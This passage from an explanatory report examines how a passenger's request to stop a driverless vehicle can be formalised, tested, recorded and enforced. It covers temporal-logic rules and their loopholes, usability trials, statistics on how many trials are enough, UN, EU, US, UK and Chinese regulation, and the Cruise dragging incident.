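- ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and", so r ∧ ¬h means "the passenger requests a stop and no listed hazard is present".
- → means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true too".
- F[0,T] means "at some moment between now and T seconds from now".
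- G means "at every moment of the trip".

A computer can check the formula against a vehicle's log. In this invented example, T is 30 seconds.

| Time after the request | Listed hazard | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | No | 50 km/h |
| 30 s (deadline) | No | 20 km/h |
| 38 s | No | 0 km/h |

The margin is the time allowed minus the time taken:

30 − 38 = −8 seconds

The car therefore fails by 8 seconds. The margin is more informative than a pass or fail alone. If a software update cuts a car's usual passing margin from 12 seconds to 2, the company can investigate before any passenger has to wait too long.

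Clock errors can make the result uncertain. If each timestamp can be wrong by a second, as European rules allow, the true delay in the example is between 36 and 40 seconds, and the car fails either way. But a logged delay of 31 seconds could be anywhere from 29 to 33, so it wouldn't show whether the car passed.

The G in the formula gives each press its own deadline, so a second press doesn't extend the first deadline. The formula also makes it easier to see than in English that a car meets the requirement if its passenger never asks it to stop, because the left side of the arrow is then never true. A company that claims full compliance over a million trips should therefore also report how many of those trips included a request.

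*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) translates traffic law for German motorways into the same kind of notation. One rule requires a car to keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front. If another driver cuts in and shortens the gap, the car has a set time to restore the distance before it is in breach. A stop rule can treat hazards the same way, giving the car more time but still requiring it to stop.

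Traffic law can also conflict with a stop request. German law bans stopping on a motorway, even on the hard shoulder. A car that pulls over there because its passenger feels sick might break that law by complying with the stop requirement, so the drafter has to decide which rule takes priority.

### Loopholes and repairs

A manufacturer could satisfy the formula and still defeat its purpose. The formula doesn't restrict where the car stops, so the car could respond to every request on a motorway by stopping in the middle lane within seven seconds. The software could also report a hazard all the time, so the left side of the arrow would never be true and the car would never have to stop.

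A car can even satisfy the formula by accident. If it stops at a red light 12 seconds after the request, it has complied, although it can then drive off with the passenger when the light turns green.

Redefining s closes the red-light loophole. Let s now mean that the vehicle is at a standstill and can't drive off until someone with the authority to do so releases it. Three more letters are needed to close the others:

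- p means that the vehicle is in a permitted stopping place.
- a means that the vehicle could safely reach such a place within 30 seconds.
- i means that the car has told the passenger that it has registered the request and where it expects to stop.

The single formula then becomes three:

Place: G ( (r ∧ a ∧ ¬h) → F[0,30] (s ∧ p) )

Cap: G ( r → F[0,90] s )

Notice: G ( r → F[0,2] i )

The cap has no exception for hazards, so a hazard can delay the stop to 90 seconds but can't cancel it. It has no exception for location either, because a car that has found nowhere better by then should stop in its lane, and it has had plenty of time to slow down gently.

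The table applies both versions to five invented cars, each of which tells its passenger promptly what it is doing.

| What the car does after a request | Original formula | Repaired rules |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the kerb after 38 seconds, with no hazard and a free kerb within reach | Fails by 8 seconds | Fails the place rule by 8 seconds |
| Stops in a motorway lane after 7 seconds, with the hard shoulder 20 seconds away | Passes | Fails the place rule |
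| Reports a hazard throughout and stops at the destination 15 minutes later | Passes | Fails the cap by 13.5 minutes |
| Waits at a red light after 12 seconds, then completes the trip | Passes | Fails the place rule if a place was within reach, and the cap |
| Slows for a lorry close behind and stops on the hard shoulder after 55 seconds | Passes | Passes |

The list of places where the vehicle may stop should depend on the road. On a quiet street, it could include the traffic lane. On a motorway, the rule would need an exception for a confirmed fire in the cabin.

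The UN has not yet settled where a vehicle may stop. In July 2026 an expert group agreed to postpone work on cases where the chosen stopping place may have contributed to a collision, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In September Canada proposed listing "stopped in lane" among a vehicle's possible resting positions, along with the shoulder and a parking spot. A manufacturer therefore can't yet look up when stopping in a live lane is acceptable.

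The repaired rules still depend on who decides whether a hazard was present and whether a place was within reach. If the driving software decides both, the manufacturer can still claim that it had no choice. An assessor should determine both independently from maps and recorded sensor data, which requires precise definitions. For example, "a vehicle too close behind" might mean one less than 1.5 seconds behind, which is 42 metres at 100 km/h. Many drivers follow more closely than that in heavy traffic, so with this definition a busy motorway would count as hazardous much of the time and the place rule would seldom apply.

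Even a familiar term can be unclear. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) reports that when UN experts discussed adding animals to the definition of "other road user" in May 2026, some asked whether an ADS should have to respond to insects.

### Whether riders can use the control

The repaired rules apply only after the car receives a request, so a car satisfies all of them even if its passenger never finds the button. If she searches for it in the dark for 25 seconds and the car stops 10 seconds after she presses it, the logged delay is 10 seconds, but she has waited 35. The car could also satisfy the notice rule by displaying its message in a language she can't read.

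No instrument can directly measure whether a rider understands a control, trusts it or could use it while frightened, so assessors have to rely on proxies, which are measurable things that tend to go with these qualities.

To assess whether riders understand the emergency button, testers can ask them, before anyone presses it, whether they expect the car to brake at once, where it will stop, whether the doors will unlock, and whether somebody will be listening. They can then compare the answers with what the car actually does. If half the riders think the button only opens a voice line, the label is poor even if the button works.

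Assessors can also measure how easily people find the control, by giving a cue, such as a recorded smoke alarm, and timing each rider until the press. The success rate is:

riders who make the request without help ÷ all riders who take part

Riders should get no more instruction than the service normally gives. The test must count riders who never find the control as failures, not leave them out of the results. If nine riders find it in four seconds and the tenth gives up after a minute, averaging only the successful times gives a misleading four seconds.

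Riders' behaviour is better evidence of trust than their answers to a questionnaire. In a trial, the car could drive past the agreed destination without explanation while the assessor counts how many riders ask it to stop. Those who don't may doubt that the button works, fear a penalty or be too polite, so the assessor has to ask them why afterwards. Too much trust is also a problem, for instance if a rider expects the emergency button to prevent collisions.

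Stress is the hardest condition to reproduce because assessors can't ethically put volunteers in a burning car. They can darken the cabin, play loud noise and set a deadline, but the volunteers still know they are safe, so the results will probably overstate how easy the control is to use. Even if nearly everyone finds the control in the test, riders might not find it in a real fire, but a control that many riders can't find in the test is clearly inadequate.

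Assessors should report results for disabled riders separately, because an average can hide a serious failure. If 176 of 180 sighted riders and 8 of 20 blind riders manage to stop the car in a trial, the overall success rate is 92 per cent. That would pass a 90 per cent threshold, even though only 40 per cent of the blind riders succeeded. A requirement should therefore set a minimum for each group, and for each seat too, since a wheelchair user may have only one place to sit. The notice to the passenger also needs a minimum for each group, because deaf riders can't hear a spoken message and blind riders can't read a written one.

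Manufacturers can improve a proxy, such as the time passengers take to find a button, without improving the control. A huge uncovered button is quick to find, but passengers will also lean on it by accident. Recording accidental presses as well as search times would make this flaw harder to hide.

### Requirements without a test, and tests without a requirement

Even a precise requirement may go unchecked if the regulation doesn't explain how to assess it. The United Kingdom found this problem in UN Regulation No. 185. Its paper of 30 September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, compares the requirements in sections 6 and 7 with the assessment provisions in section 8. It identifies requirements with no specific assessment provision, assessment provisions with no corresponding requirement, and examples of problematic differences in wording.

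Some hypothetical cases show how such mismatches could affect a stop request. If the regulation requires a stop control but section 8 doesn't mention it, one authority may test the button on a track while another accepts a paragraph in the safety case. If section 8 requires assessors to time the car's reply to the passenger but the regulation doesn't require a reply, a car that doesn't reply for a minute could do badly in the assessment yet still comply with the regulation. If the requirement refers to a standstill but the assessment refers to a mitigated risk condition, a car that stops in a fast lane might meet the requirement but fail the assessment.

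The UK asked whether to keep section 8 as it is, align it with the requirements, simplify it, remove it or merge it into other sections. Removing it would end the inconsistencies, but each authority would then have to devise its own checks. Under the United Nations agreement that covers the regulation, countries recognise one another's approvals, so a lenient check in one country could let a car into many others. Putting each assessment provision next to its requirement would take more work, but it would be easy to spot a missing provision.

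In October the UK submitted a longer list of drafting problems, including undefined terms such as "area of operation" and no provision for reactivating the system after a fault has cleared, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UK also found it unclear how user information requirements would be assessed. This is a particular concern for passengers because a manufacturer could be required to explain a control to them while authorities have no agreed way to check that it did.

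The UN is also drafting a guidance document that explains the requirements without adding obligations and may be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The document could advise assessors to press the stop button and time the result, but it couldn't set a time limit that the regulation doesn't contain.

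## Checking compliance before approval and in service

The checks on a stop button depend on where the car operates. In Hamburg, a public authority must approve the vehicle type before the manufacturer can put it on the market. In Phoenix, the manufacturer certifies its own vehicle against federal safety standards. None of those standards requires a stop button, so nobody has to check that it works.

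### Who allows a vehicle to carry passengers

Under EU type approval, a manufacturer applies to the approval authority of one member state, such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority. The authority can pass the testing to a technical service, a laboratory it has designated. An approval from one member state is valid in the others, but it covers only the vehicle. The European Commission leaves member states free to regulate how fully automated vehicles operate in traffic and in local transport, so an approved shuttle may still need a permit before it can carry passengers.

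UN Regulation No. 185 will work in much the same way among countries that have joined the UN's 1958 agreement on vehicle approvals. They include Britain, Japan and most of Europe, but not the United States, Canada or China.

In the United States, the road safety agency NHTSA checks vehicles mainly after they go on sale. It tests some and investigates complaints. It can order a recall if a vehicle breaches a standard or has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. NHTSA could therefore demand the repair of a stop button that fails dangerously, even though no standard required the manufacturer to fit one.

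American states decide who may operate driverless vehicles on their roads. California requires permits from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) allows a company to run cars without a driver, and requires a link that lets passengers and a remote operator talk if something fails. The Public Utilities Commission allows the company to carry the public, and asks for a plan for keeping passengers safe.

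Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises the vehicle, and a named company is responsible for how it drives. If nobody aboard has to be ready to drive, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The government plans to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027. Until then, companies can run passenger services under a separate permit scheme. Permit holders must publish reports on how they protect passengers and serve older and disabled people.

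Chinese cities issue permits for robotaxi services, while national ministries control which vehicle types may be sold. A mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, will apply to new types of level 3 and level 4 vehicles from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Under the standard, a level 3 car whose user fails to take over must be able to change lanes and must aim for the roadside, stopping in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. China's representative told the UN's working party in January that the national rules build on the draft global regulation but add more detailed provisions.

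| Regime | Who certifies or permits | What passengers are owed | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A member state's approval authority | A way to request a stop and to leave a stationary vehicle | Withdrawal of approval, recall, fines |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | A participating country's approval authority | Reportedly a stop request, at least in vehicles with no driver's seat | Withdrawal of approval |
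| United States, federal | The manufacturer | No specific control over the trip | Recall, civil penalties |
| California | Two state agencies | A voice link to a remote operator and a passenger safety plan | Restricted or suspended permits, fines |
| Britain | The government, which also licenses operators | Whatever the authorisation, licence or permit requires | Fines, suspension, prosecution |
| China | National ministries for vehicles, cities for services | Mostly what the local permit requires | Suspended or withdrawn permits |

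### What force the UN rules have

The UN's vehicle forum adopted both Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on 24 June 2026, but they bind different people.

Regulation No. 185 sets conditions that a manufacturer must meet to get an approval. According to the United Nations, it will enter into force when the objection period ends in late January 2027, unless too many governments object. A country that objects, or says it isn't ready, doesn't have to apply it on that date. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* gave the wait as about one month, but the treaty notice rules that out for No. 185.

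Global Technical Regulation No. 26 binds governments, but only loosely. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party to the underlying 1998 agreement is expected to begin incorporating all or part of such a regulation into its own law, and a party that decides it can't do so has to tell the forum why in writing. Until a country incorporates the regulation, manufacturers there have no new duty to passengers. Canada will probably update its standards in the coming years, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). An American standard would need figures from another source, because the draft set no objective, quantitative performance requirements, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

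Regulation No. 185 could be in force for about two months before assessors and authorities have official guidance on it. The guidance document covers the structure of a safety case, confirmatory tests and templates for reporting incidents. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group settled nearly 60 requests for changes to the document in July and plans to submit it in November 2026, for adoption in March 2027.

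A new group begins the second phase of work with a meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. It takes over work on data recorders and must agree by consensus on the draft amendments due by January 2029. Its agenda includes remote assistance, stopping places and how users switch features on and off. A separate workshop, which runs until November 2028, lets authorities compare how they apply the rules. The workshop may help passengers sooner, because authorities could agree on a common way to time requests to stop without waiting for an amendment.

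### One stop request, from the documents to the road

Annex III of the European Commission's regulation sets out the checks for a manufacturer seeking EU approval of a driverless shuttle, for example one with a stop button at each of its eight seats.

Checking starts with the manufacturer's documents. The manufacturer must list every input to the automated driving system (ADS) and describe how each one affects its behaviour, so the list should include the stop buttons. It must also show how the units are connected and which signals have priority on a shared data line. An assessor can find serious faults in these documents, such as a stop signal that passes through the entertainment computer and has to wait for video data.

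The safety case then argues that the design is safe enough. The hazard analysis behind it must cover misuse, occupants' mistakes, lost connections and problems with the remote operator. The manufacturer might argue, for example, that each button has two separate wires, so a single break can't block a request. The assessor can check the reasoning and ask for evidence. But if the engineers forgot that both wires run through the same plug, the argument will look complete and the assessor may miss the problem too.

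Some driving software is hard to explain, even for its developers. Japan raised this problem with the UN working group in October 2026, referring to end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does the whole driving task. Its paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists concerns that decisions are hard to understand, behaviour is hard to reproduce and the cause of an accident is hard to find. If the stop request is an input to such a model, engineers can't point to a rule that makes the shuttle stop. A manufacturer can avoid this problem by handling the request in separate, simpler software that can override the model.

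The shuttle's maker may also buy the ADS from another company. In October the United Kingdom discussed whether authorities could approve an ADS separately from the vehicle. This would save repeated assessments when several vehicles use the same system, but the UK acknowledged that the requirements are hard to split and that legal responsibility could become unclear. For a stop request, for example, the vehicle maker fits the button and the supplier writes the software that responds to it, so the button and the software could each pass their own checks while the connection between them fails.

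The authority also audits the manufacturer's safety management system, the processes it uses to find and fix dangers. The manufacturer needs a certificate for this system, valid for at most three years. An auditor could pick one rider's complaint that the shuttle ignored the button, then find out who read it, how they investigated and whether anyone changed the software. Without a sound complaints process, the manufacturer may never learn that the button has stopped working, though having one doesn't show that the button works. The European Commission widened these rules in March 2026, so the manufacturer must now make sure that any organisation involved in developing, building or deploying the ADS, including service providers, meets the safety management requirements. That could include the company that answers riders' complaints.

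Simulation lets manufacturers test thousands of stop requests in traffic that would be dangerous to arrange on the road, such as with a lorry close behind or a cyclist alongside. The manufacturer has to show that the simulation agrees with physical tests. If the simulated shuttle stops 38 metres after a request and the real one takes 45 metres, the model needs correcting before anyone relies on it. A simulation usually starts after the request has reached the software, so it can't reveal a stuck button. The European Commission doesn't accept simulation as a substitute for the physical tests the regulation prescribes.

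On a test track, the assessor can press all eight buttons and time the stops with independent equipment. Under Annex III, the authority also simulates faults in individual units, so the assessor could disconnect one of the two wires, or the mobile antenna, and press again. The passenger should get a response each time. According to Sidley, the draft global regulation requires immediate feedback on success or failure when a user tries to activate an ADS feature. An assessor could reasonably check for the same feedback when a passenger tries to stop the vehicle.

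Manufacturers could program driving software to recognise a track test and perform better during it. In 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. Developers could also tune the software for the manoeuvres that assessors usually choose. Assessors can make this harder by varying the speed, the seat and the moment of the request without telling the manufacturer beforehand.

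Testing on public roads exposes the shuttle to drivers who follow too closely and kerbs full of parked vans. However, the assessor can't set fire to a seat there, and a day of driving might include only a dozen stop requests. If the shuttle fails to respond to one request in a hundred, a day with twelve requests has about an 89 per cent chance of missing the fault.

All of these checks can take place without ordinary passengers. Annex III lists testing with real end users as one suitable kind of validation but doesn't require it. Only this kind of test starts with someone who wants to get out and doesn't already know how. Engineers are poor substitutes because they know where the button is. Ordinary riders also know after their first attempt, so a test of whether people can find the button should count only each rider's first try.

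### How many successful trials are enough

A dozen successes are weak evidence, but a manufacturer can't go on testing for ever. Suppose that the shuttle responds correctly in every trial. If its true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is pⁿ. To claim a success rate of at least p with 95 per cent confidence, the tester needs enough trials that a shuttle with a lower rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

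pⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln p

For a success rate of 99 per cent, this gives 2.996 ÷ 0.01005, or 298.1, which rounds up to 299 trials. The last column of the table applies each rate to an imaginary service whose passengers make 1,000 stop requests a week.

| Success rate to support | Trials needed, with no failures | Failed requests per week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 100 |
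| 99% | 299 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 1 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 0.1 |

Each extra nine in the required success rate multiplies the number of trials by about ten. A manufacturer can run 299 stops on a track in a few days, but 2,995 stops with new riders would be a large and expensive study. The required rate should depend on what else the passenger can do if the button fails. If she still has a working call button and the car will stop at the next junction anyway, 99 per cent may be acceptable for an ordinary request to pull over, but it seems too low for an emergency stop.

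A single failure raises the number of trials needed to support a 99 per cent success rate from 299 to 473, if the tester planned for one failure from the start. A manufacturer can't discard a failed run and start again. A shuttle that succeeds exactly 99 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Over ten such runs, the chance of at least one without a failure is about 40 per cent. The authority should therefore ask for the test plan in advance and for the results of every run, unless the manufacturer has changed the system between runs.

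The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. If a technician presses the same button 299 times on the same dry track, that is close to repeating a single trial. Suppose the track has good mobile reception and the stop signal gets lost only when the shuttle has no mobile connection. The button will then work in all 299 trials.

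Statisticians often use an approximate correction for results that come in groups:

effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of trials in each setting, and ρ measures how similar the results within a setting are, from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (complete similarity). For example, 300 successful trials might consist of 30 presses in each of ten settings. If ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to only about 19 independent trials and support a success rate of about 86 per cent. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to ten, one for each setting, and support a rate of 74 per cent.

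If every test succeeds, engineers can't estimate ρ, because they have no failures to check for clustering. They have to judge it from how the system could fail. A worn switch might fail at random, so pressing it repeatedly is useful, but a software error tends to recur whenever the same conditions do. Testing software once in each of 300 different settings is therefore much better than testing it 30 times in each of ten.

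Even 299 varied trials support only a claim about average performance. The shuttle might reach 99 per cent overall but fail regularly in tunnels, which few of its trips pass through. To support 99 per cent separately for three kinds of road, by day and by night, with and without a connection, the tester would need 299 trials in each of 12 combinations, or 3,588 in all. Software updates add to the work, because results from the old version count for the new one only if the manufacturer can show that the update didn't affect the stop request.

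### What the vehicle's records can prove

A large fleet soon produces more passenger stop requests than any test programme, but these requests can serve as evidence only if they are recorded in a useful form. The EU's list of recorded events still has no entry for a passenger's stop request, as the March 2026 amendment left the list unchanged. A request can therefore appear only as the stored reason for another event, such as a minimal risk manoeuvre.

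| What the record contains | What an auditor can prove | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A manoeuvre with a passenger's request as the reason, and a final stop | The vehicle responded, and how long the manoeuvre took, to within two seconds | How long the passenger waited before it began |
| A manoeuvre with no useful reason | The vehicle stopped | Whether anyone asked it to |
| No manoeuvre | The vehicle recorded no stop of this kind | Whether nobody pressed the button, the signal got lost or the software refused |

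The last row is the most troubling, because it lets a company truthfully report that its records contain no failed stop requests.

It is unclear whether the UN rules have closed this gap. A car with an ADS carries a recorder that TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* compares to an aircraft's black box. Among other things, it logs whether the ADS was in control, when an emergency manoeuvre began and whether the system asked the user to take over. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an April 2026 proposal to amend the draft regulation would also require images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. These images could show whether a lorry really was too close for the car to stop, but only if the passenger's request counts as a triggering event. Even then, they would miss most of a 90-second search for a lay-by.

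A UK paper of September 2026 discusses several reasons for stops under the UN rules, including collisions, faults and remote termination. GlobalAutoRegs' summary doesn't mention a passenger's request as one of them, but the recorder may still have an entry for it. Until an authority has confirmed such an entry in the adopted data annex, auditors should ask manufacturers for more than the minimum.

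A manufacturer could fill the gap fairly cheaply by recording each press twice, once at the button and once when the ADS receives it. If a press appears only in the first record, the signal never reached the ADS. If it appears in both but the car didn't stop, the ADS must have delayed or rejected the request, and should have stored a reason.

When a vehicle's storage is full, new records replace the oldest. The European Commission recommends storage for 2,500 timestamps, which it equates with six months of use, or about 14 a day. A busy shuttle that records 50 events a day would fill it in 50 days, so if a passenger complains after two months, the evidence might be gone. A simple remedy is to copy the records whenever a passenger requests a stop or complains. The ADS must also identify the software version in use at each event, which would let an auditor check whether failures began after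 a particular update.

### Reports and inspections

EU manufacturers must monitor safety-relevant incidents caused by the ADS and report the relevant ones to the authorities and the Commission. In the United States, a standing order from NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, the most serious of them within five days. Both systems detect collisions much better than they detect a loss of passenger control. If a robotaxi does not respond to a frightened passenger for ten minutes but then completes the trip safely, the company may not have to report it.

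Newer safety measures also fail to cover passenger control. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research to the UN working group on indicators that might give early warning of danger. In a data set with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883. This means the indicator would rate a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. That is a good result, but a car can keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead and still not let passengers out. Regulators would need a separate indicator for passenger control, such as the share of stop requests that succeed within the time limit.

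Regular vehicle inspections could catch worn-out buttons. The European Commission requires that inspectors be able to check the failure warning signal and, through an electronic connection, the software's integrity, but it doesn't mention pressing the stop button. That test would take less than a minute per seat and would find a corroded switch or a button blocked with chewing gum.

Inspectors could also ride unannounced as ordinary passengers. If they took 299 trips at random times and places, asked the car to pull over once on each, and succeeded every time, the results would support a success rate of at least 99 per cent. At $20 a ride, the fares would total about $6,000. The trips would be much closer to statistically independent than trials on a track, and the company couldn't prepare for them.

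The inspectors could then compare their notes with the company's records. If the company recorded only 280 of the 299 requests, its figures omit about 6 per cent. Emergency stops would be harder to check this way, since an unnecessary stop in fast traffic endangers other people. Inspectors would have to test them only on quiet streets and rely on track tests for motorways.

### Enforcement and penalties

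In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. Under a California law that took effect on 1 July 2026, officers can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice on to the DMV, which can take it into account when deciding whether to restrict or suspend a permit, but the notice isn't a fine.

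The notices are valuable because they give the DMV information that doesn't come from the company. However, they do little for passengers, because an officer can issue one only for a suspected traffic offence. A car that passes free parking spaces after its passenger asks it to stop may not have broken any traffic law.

Outside evidence was also important in Austin, Texas, where cameras on school buses recorded Waymos passing the buses while children were getting on or off. Waymo updated its software, but the school district reported further cases. The company issued a recall in December 2025. The cameras gave the authorities much more reason to doubt that the first update had worked, but no camera outside the company's control records what happens when a passenger presses a stop button.

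Possible penalties vary widely. The EU's general law on vehicle approval allows the Commission to fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each non-compliant vehicle. For a full year's quota of 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type, the maximum would be €45 million. Such a fine might persuade a manufacturer to repair a faulty stop button, but only if somebody can prove the fault. For a company that carries passengers, losing a permit is usually worse than a fine because it stops the business at once.

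### Cruise and the missing part of the video

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about six metres. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it was moving the car out of traffic as it would after a minor crash.

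Cruise staff met the DMV the next day and played a video. The DMV said that the video it saw ended with the car's first stop and that nobody mentioned the dragging, which it learned about from another agency. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

Cruise at first insisted that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had intended to play all of it but had trouble with the internet connection. They knew about the dragging but didn't point it out because they expected the video to make it clear. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not conclude that the staff had set out to deceive the DMV. Regardless of intent, the DMV had an incomplete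 account of the most important seconds and no recording of its own.

Cruise's financial penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a small amount for a company of its size. It paid $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA after leaving the dragging out of the crash reports it sent to NHTSA. It also agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. The suspension cost Cruise far more because it halted the service, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work.

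The truth came out fairly quickly because the crash had left a badly injured woman, a video and several agencies investigating. But a failed stop request may leave only the passenger's word. To check her account, a regulator needs the right to copy the raw data directly, without waiting for the company to select and present it. Britain's 2024 Act makes it a crime to give false safety information or withhold it, and a named senior manager can be personally liable. This should make staff more willing to speak up when a video fails to play in full.

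### Should companies argue their own case?

Regulators have relied on safety cases for decades in other dangerous industries. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended that every operator submit a safety case. The inquiry's reasoning applies fairly well to automated vehicles. The company understands its own system best, and a regulator's checklist is likely to be out of date. A company that only has to follow a checklist may also stop thinking about dangers that aren't on it.

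The manufacturer has to revise its safety case when the vehicle or its surroundings change, for instance when an update alters what the stop button does. The European Commission still holds the manufacturer responsible for the vehicle's safety after approval, so the manufacturer can't defend itself by saying that the authority accepted its safety case.

Critics reply that companies end up assessing their own products. The company chooses the hazards, the evidence and the acceptable level of risk, and the authority only spot-checks a file that may run to thousands of pages. Wanting the product approved can distort the company's argument even if everyone involved is honest.

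A Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, although it had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the danger and left many other hazards unresolved. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and the organisations that should have challenged them didn't do so effectively. A robotaxi company with millions of uneventful trips could easily make the same mistake by assuming that a button passengers have hardly ever pressed is safe.

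The critics are right about the danger, but a return to fixed tests alone would again let manufacturers design vehicles that comply only when tested, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions. Type approval by a public authority doesn't remove the conflict of interest either, because manufacturers can choose which country's authority to apply to and often pay the laboratory that tests their vehicles. A strict authority may therefore lose work to a lenient one.

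A stop request is one of the easier parts of a safety case for outsiders to check, because anyone can press the button and time the vehicle's response. By comparison, it may take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to establish whether an ADS drives more safely than a careful human. The manufacturer could still argue for its own design, as long as the authority sets the time limit, chooses some of the trials and sends its own riders.
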